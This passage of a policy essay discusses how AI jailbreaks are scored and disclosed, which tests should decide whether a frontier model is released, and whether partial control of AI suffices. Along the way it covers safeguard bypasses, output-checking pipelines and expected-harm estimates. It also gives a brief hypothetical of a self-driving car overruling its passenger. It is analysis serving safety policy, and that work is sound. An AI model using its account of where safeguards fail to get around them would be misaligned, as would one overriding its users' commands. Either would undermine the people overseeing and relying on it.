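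Who scores a jailbreak also matters. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, says in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. A common scale would give researchers a firmer basis for these arguments, but a company that scores its own jailbreaks could still give itself a low number for capability gain. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body such as OWASP to own the standard. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, proposed its own system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). This makes it less likely that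 every company will use a different scale, but the industry would still be grading itself.

### What each test would have decided in June

A severity scale rates a jailbreak, but somebody still has to decide how severe a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Several proposals since June start instead with what must be shown about a model before its release.

In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so a test of ability alone would treat them alike. A decision about public release would therefore also need a test of the safeguards. FAR.AI offers one in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it launched in July with the results described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.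 The standard includes only defences that at least some developers already use, so no company can object that it is technically impossible.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further, proposing that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set the safeguards that each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check the safeguards.

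These tests would have led to different decisions about Fable 5 on 12 June.

| Test for release | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can get past the safeguards | Withdraw | One narrow bypass is enough to fail |
| Nobody has found a universal jailbreak | Keep | Testers had found none in thousands of hours |
| Known jailbreaks add no serious capability | Keep | In Anthropic's tests, weaker models did the same work |
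| The government must clear any model at Mythos's level | Hold until cleared | Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 |
| The safeguards include defences that other developers already use | Probably keep | Fable 5 was one of two models whose safeguards held in FAR.AI's tests that July |
| The safeguards match an official hazard level | No decision possible | No agency had defined the levels |

A ban on models with known universal jailbreaks would have left Fable 5 on sale. It would have kept GPT-5.5, for which AISI had found such a jailbreak that spring, off the market until someone could confirm that OpenAI's repairs had worked. The government did the opposite because it was more worried about what Fable 5 could do than about how easily someone could jailbreak it. Both considerations matter, since the expected harm depends on how likely attackers are to succeed and on what the model can then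 do for them. Of the proposals in the table, only the hazard-level one is designed to weigh the two together, but it leaves the hard part, setting the levels, to the agencies.

Testing before release did not prevent the dispute. The US government, AISI and several private organisations helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, yet Amazon's report reached officials within three days. A government that approves a model will therefore need a rule for handling the next bypass. If that rule is based on capability gain, someone other than the developer will need to run the comparison with weaker models within hours. In June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes, and the company published its full comparison 18 days later.

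European rules leave a similar judgement to the regulator. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to make their safeguards sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaks, but the code doesn't define how robust is sufficient. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to restrict a model's access to the market, as The Next Web reported that month. A single narrow jailbreak probably wouldn't make a model fail the code's robustness standard, but a company can't be certain in advance.

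Anthropic has adopted a stricter policy than the one it defended in June. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The same policy in June would have kept Fable 5 from the public, though vetted defenders could still have used Mythos 5. But the pause binds only Anthropic, so a rival could still release an equally capable model if it decides its own filters are good enough.

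## Is partial control enough?

Nobody in this dispute expects perfect filters, so a company that holds back a model until its filters improve must eventually decide that they are good enough. Roman Yampolskiy, who directs a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville, thinks partial control will usually fall short. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society can manage the remaining risk if most of the protection comes from outside the model.

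### Yampolskiy's case

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) asks how people could stay safely in control of something more intelligent than they are. He distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway |
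| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no command, and stops at a gym because it thinks the passenger would benefit from a workout |

Explicit control leaves the user in charge but unsafe, while delegated control puts the machine in charge, and the user has to hope that its judgement is good. Yampolskiy argues that the two types in between only trade some safety for some control, and guarantee neither. Misuse makes the trade harder because a machine has to be able to overrule its users in order to refuse criminals, and it can then overrule its other users too.

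His formal argument against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!", which a machine can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. This proves that no machine can follow every conceivable order, but it matters little in practice, since a car that ignored this one order would still be a good car.

Yampolskiy accepts that some control is possible in some situations, but thinks it likely that "partial control is insufficient in most cases". He bases this view on the worst case, an AI that keeps improving itself until it far surpasses people, and leaves average cases to future work. He reasons that a solution to the hardest case would also solve the easier ones. But the hardest case could be impossible to control while easier ones are manageable. He says that a tic-tac-toe program, for example, is fully controllable. Today's models with tools are somewhere between that program and his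 worst case.

He also sees some value in partial measures. He told ZME Science that safety measures can guide current AI systems but don't eliminate the risk of unintended consequences, and he recommended enforced safety standards, more transparency and better oversight. His objection is based on the stakes, not on any theorem: when a failure could destroy humanity, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

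### From "not every system" to "not this one"

Yampolskiy also relies on results from computer science, including a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether running it will harm people. The proof uses the same kind of construction as the filter theorems based on the halting problem. Yampolskiy notes that it covers "only" arbitrary programs.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies the idea to agents. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, but one connected to a computer with unlimited memory could carry out any computation. In the paper's example, an agent runs a dangerous program only after a harmless one finishes, so the halting problem again rules out perfect prediction.

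Real agents have limited memory and time, so a checker could in principle compute everything they might do. Franco and Gershenson prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means every known method can take exponentially longer as those limits grow. They also show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

None of this shows that a particular agent is unsafe, or that nobody can prove it safe. Pérez-Acle (2026) makes this distinction in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, which describes a gatekeeper who reads each program an AI has written and decides whether it may run. The program must never perform a particular forbidden action, which the paper calls opening the safe. Watching a program will eventually expose any violation, but no finite set of checkable rules can certify every program that will never commit one.

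In one example, a program looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it would require proving the conjecture, which is still an open problem. A gatekeeper can refuse to run it, since nobody needs a program like that. Pérez-Acle's simulations, which included 2.2 million random programs, suggest that such obstacles come from programs designed to cause trouble and are not typical. The paper also shows that a gatekeeper can have a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse, without having to judge every other program.

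Engineers use this freedom to write programs that are easier to prove correct. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) explains that no proof tool can be fully automatic for all programs, so people have to help the tool with some of them. For many loops, for example, they supply an invariant, which is a statement that remains true each time the loop repeats. Non-experts find invariants hard to write, so undecidability makes verification laborious but not impossible. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose the same approach for AI. They accept that no algorithm can check whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but argue that developers could build aligned models from operations already proved to be aligned.

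Yampolskiy anticipates this reply. He agrees that developers could in theory design an AI to be verifiable, but doubts that the first general AI will come from people who try. A large machine learning conference attracts about 10,000 people, and its safety workshop about 100. He calculates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, they would have only about a 9% chance of building general AI first, which leaves about a 91% chance of having to deal with an arbitrary AI.

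Attendance at a workshop is weak evidence of who will build what. The calculation also uses "arbitrary" in two senses. An AI built by people who neglected safety is still one particular program, and the theorem doesn't rule out verifying it.

Engineers can prove that an interpreter enforces its rules, as in the LLMbda calculus, because they can state those rules exactly. They can't yet do this for a model's judgement about whom to help. Developers train language models instead of writing them line by line, and nobody has a precise definition of "never helps an attacker" to check a model against, partly because the same answer can help an attacker and a defender. So neither the theorems nor formal verification can currently settle whether a general-purpose model can be safe enough.

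### Defences outside the model

Security engineers have never had unbreakable systems, so they try to make break-ins difficult, notice them quickly and repair the damage. A safe that takes a thief an hour to open is good enough if the guards always arrive within twenty minutes.

Yampolskiy starts from the same premise but is more pessimistic. His Fundamental Thesis of Security is that every security system eventually fails, and that anyone whose system hasn't failed should "just wait longer". But the length of the wait matters. A system with a 1% chance of failing each year will probably fail within 69 years. If repairs halve that chance every year, though, the total chance of failure never exceeds 2%.

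Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) builds on the engineers' approach. They return to their earlier point about context and conclude that teaching models to refuse misuse will always be a brittle defence. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things".

If an attacker uses AI to write an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password, the main defences would be filters on the company's mail server, browsers that block fake login pages, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training. These work whichever model wrote the email, including one the attacker runs at home. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against giving a model much more information about its users so that it can judge their intentions, because attackers could try to steal that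 information. They still see some value in refusals, which deter casual attackers.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want governments to invest in resilience, which is society's capacity to deal with harm. Resilience includes making harm less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, and limiting the damage when harm does occur. They call it the most neglected defence and say it must become central, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If only a few organisations had such models, controlling access to them would do more good.

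If resilience is neglected, much of it doesn't exist yet. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government is bad at, whereas restricting a few AI companies needs only executive action. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI use in America's critical infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. A company deciding whether to release a model this year has to consider the defences that hospitals and power stations have now.

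### Checking what the model produces

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks companies can still make the model's side of the defence much stronger. In *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing*, written during the dispute over Fable 5, Goertzel compares a model to a house, which nobody can make impossible to burgle. The essay proposes that language models generate answers and that more rigorous software judge them:

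1. If an answer might be risky, the system holds it in quarantine.
2. Several programs translate it into a formal description of what it does, what it needs and what they couldn't determine. If the answer is a program, the system can also run it in a sealed test environment.
3. Any checker can raise an alarm, but none can clear an answer merely by finding nothing wrong.
4. A reasoning system combines these findings with evidence about the user, such as proof that they control the code in question. It records both how safe the answer seems and how strong the evidence is.
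5. The system releases the answer, refuses it or releases part of it.

If a user uploads code and asks for a security repair, the system might provide the repair and a test but withhold a step-by-step attack. It would then recheck the edited answer before sending it.

This design has an advantage over an ordinary filter, because running a program reveals behaviour that its text can hide. But language models do some of the translation in step 2, and a mistake there could make a precise check worthless. Goertzel would look for such mistakes by translating the description back and comparing it with the original, and would treat anything the checkers couldn't analyse as a risk.

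That caution will cause false alarms. If ten checkers each wrongly flag 2% of harmless answers, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag 18%. Goertzel says the mechanisms already work but reports no tests of them, so it's unclear how many legitimate users would be affected. The test in the example could also help an attacker, like the test scripts in the Fable 5 dispute.

Goertzel argues that an open community could supply better checkers than any one company, because specialists working separately are less likely to share blind spots. Goertzel accepts that anyone can download an open model and run it without the checkers, but thinks most people will use the convenient, protected version, so defenders will greatly outnumber attackers. Whether partial control is enough depends on how much harm the remaining attackers can do.

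### One failure rate, three kinds of harm

Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a year to get a model's help with each of three crimes, and one attempt in 1,000 gets past the model's safeguards. Attackers then get help with each crime ten times a year. These figures and those below are invented to show how much the results of the same failure rate can differ.

| | Fraud | Attack on software | Engineered pathogen |
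|---|---|---|---|
| Successes a year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Harm from each success | $5,000 | $1 million a day until someone repairs the flaw | A 1 in 1,000 chance of a release that kills a million people |
| Expected harm a year | $50,000 | $300 million if repairs take 30 days; $30 million if they take 3 | 10,000 deaths |
| What people can do afterwards | Refund the victim and close the account | Repair the flaw everywhere | Treat the sick and slow the spread |

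A bank could treat fraud as a business cost. For software, repairing flaws ten times faster does as much good as making safeguards ten times harder to beat. Each attack that defenders notice also helps them stop the next one. For this reason, Goertzel considers most harm from software attacks recoverable, although an attack that cuts off a hospital's power may kill people before anyone can install a repair.

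The pathogen is different because nobody can recall it once it is released. In most years nothing would happen, and the safeguards would appear to be working. But the chance of at least one release within ten years would be nearly 10%, and the first release could be the disaster the safeguards were supposed to prevent.

With better safeguards alone, reducing the expected deaths from 10,000 a year to one would require cutting the failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10 million. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, testers would need about 30 million representative attempts without a single success. A new kind of attack could still make that result irrelevant. This supports Yampolskiy's view that partial control of a model is not enough when one failure could be catastrophic.

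Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the figures because they think estimates of catastrophic risk from AI have no sound basis, with no record of similar events and no precise model to calculate from. Far fewer people would try to make a pathogen than to commit fraud, and with 100 attempts a year instead of 10,000, expected deaths would fall to 100. But uncertainty about the figures doesn't make the model safe, and it weakens the claim that the risk is acceptable as much as the claim that it isn't.

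Narayanan and Kapoor's better reply is that defences outside the model could reduce the 1 in 1,000 chance that its help leads to a release. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. If companies that make DNA to order screened customers and orders well enough to cut that chance to 1 in 100,000, expected deaths would fall a hundredfold. Making the model's safeguards fail a hundred times less often would have the same effect, but screening would also work against attackers who use an unprotected model or no model at all. They therefore see bioterrorism as no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and think governments should address this existing danger directly.

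Yampolskiy could answer that screening is another security system and will sometimes fail too. That is a reason to use both screening and safeguards in the model. They may not fail independently, though, because someone skilled enough to evade one may be unusually good at evading the other. A model that could coach a beginner through laboratory work would make practical skill less of an obstacle. The argument for relying on defences outside the model is therefore strongest where attackers need something physical that a model can't supply.

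### Can safeguards keep up?

Yampolskiy expects control to decline as AI becomes more capable and acts more independently. He illustrates this with a graph, but its curves are not based on measurements. The evidence from recent models is mixed. Resistance to prompt injection has improved, but Fable 5.1 was easier to persuade than Fable 5.

Society can end up worse off even if safeguards fail less often. If safeguards halve the number of successful attacks each year while better models triple the harm from each one, the expected harm grows by half every year and is more than seven times as great after five years. Whether safeguards are keeping up depends on both trends, but companies have published far more about how often attacks succeed than about how much harm a successful attack could do.

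Companies could hold back their most capable models until the safeguards improve. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this gains at most a few months, because publicly available models soon catch up. They accept that testing models before release can be worthwhile if defenders use the time to prepare. But a few months is enough to fix a program and probably not enough to develop and distribute a new vaccine, so the same delay helps much more against software attacks than against pathogens.

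### Who gains from wide access?

Kapoor and Narayanan point to programs that for years have searched software for flaws far faster than people can. These tools are free to everyone, including criminals, but they have become a standard part of defence. Defenders can test their own systems more thoroughly than an outsider can and fix the flaws they find. The transition still caused some harm. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

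Whether defenders benefit more depends on who acts first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a new model can find 90 of them. If the program's maker uses the model first and every customer installs the fixes, attackers with the same model find nothing new. If a hospital takes a month to install them, attackers have a month to use any of the 90 flaws against it. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places at real risk, and want them to get help with AI-assisted testing.

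Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will change the economy slowly because organisations take time to adopt it, though the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will be slow to spread. Slow adoption would be bad for defence, which creates a difficulty for Kapoor and Narayanan's wider argument. They acknowledge that a hospital's security team has to wait for its organisation to adopt new tools, while an attacker doesn't. If they are right about slow adoption, wide access could help attackers first, unless someone pays to speed up adoption by defenders.

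In biology, defenders can't count on the same advantage. Finding a software flaw is most of the work of repairing it, but Goertzel points out that knowing how to make a pathogen is a different skill from protecting people from one. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures among the technologies needed for a fast response. These could greatly reduce deaths from a pathogen release, but people have to manufacture and install them, which takes much longer than downloading a model.
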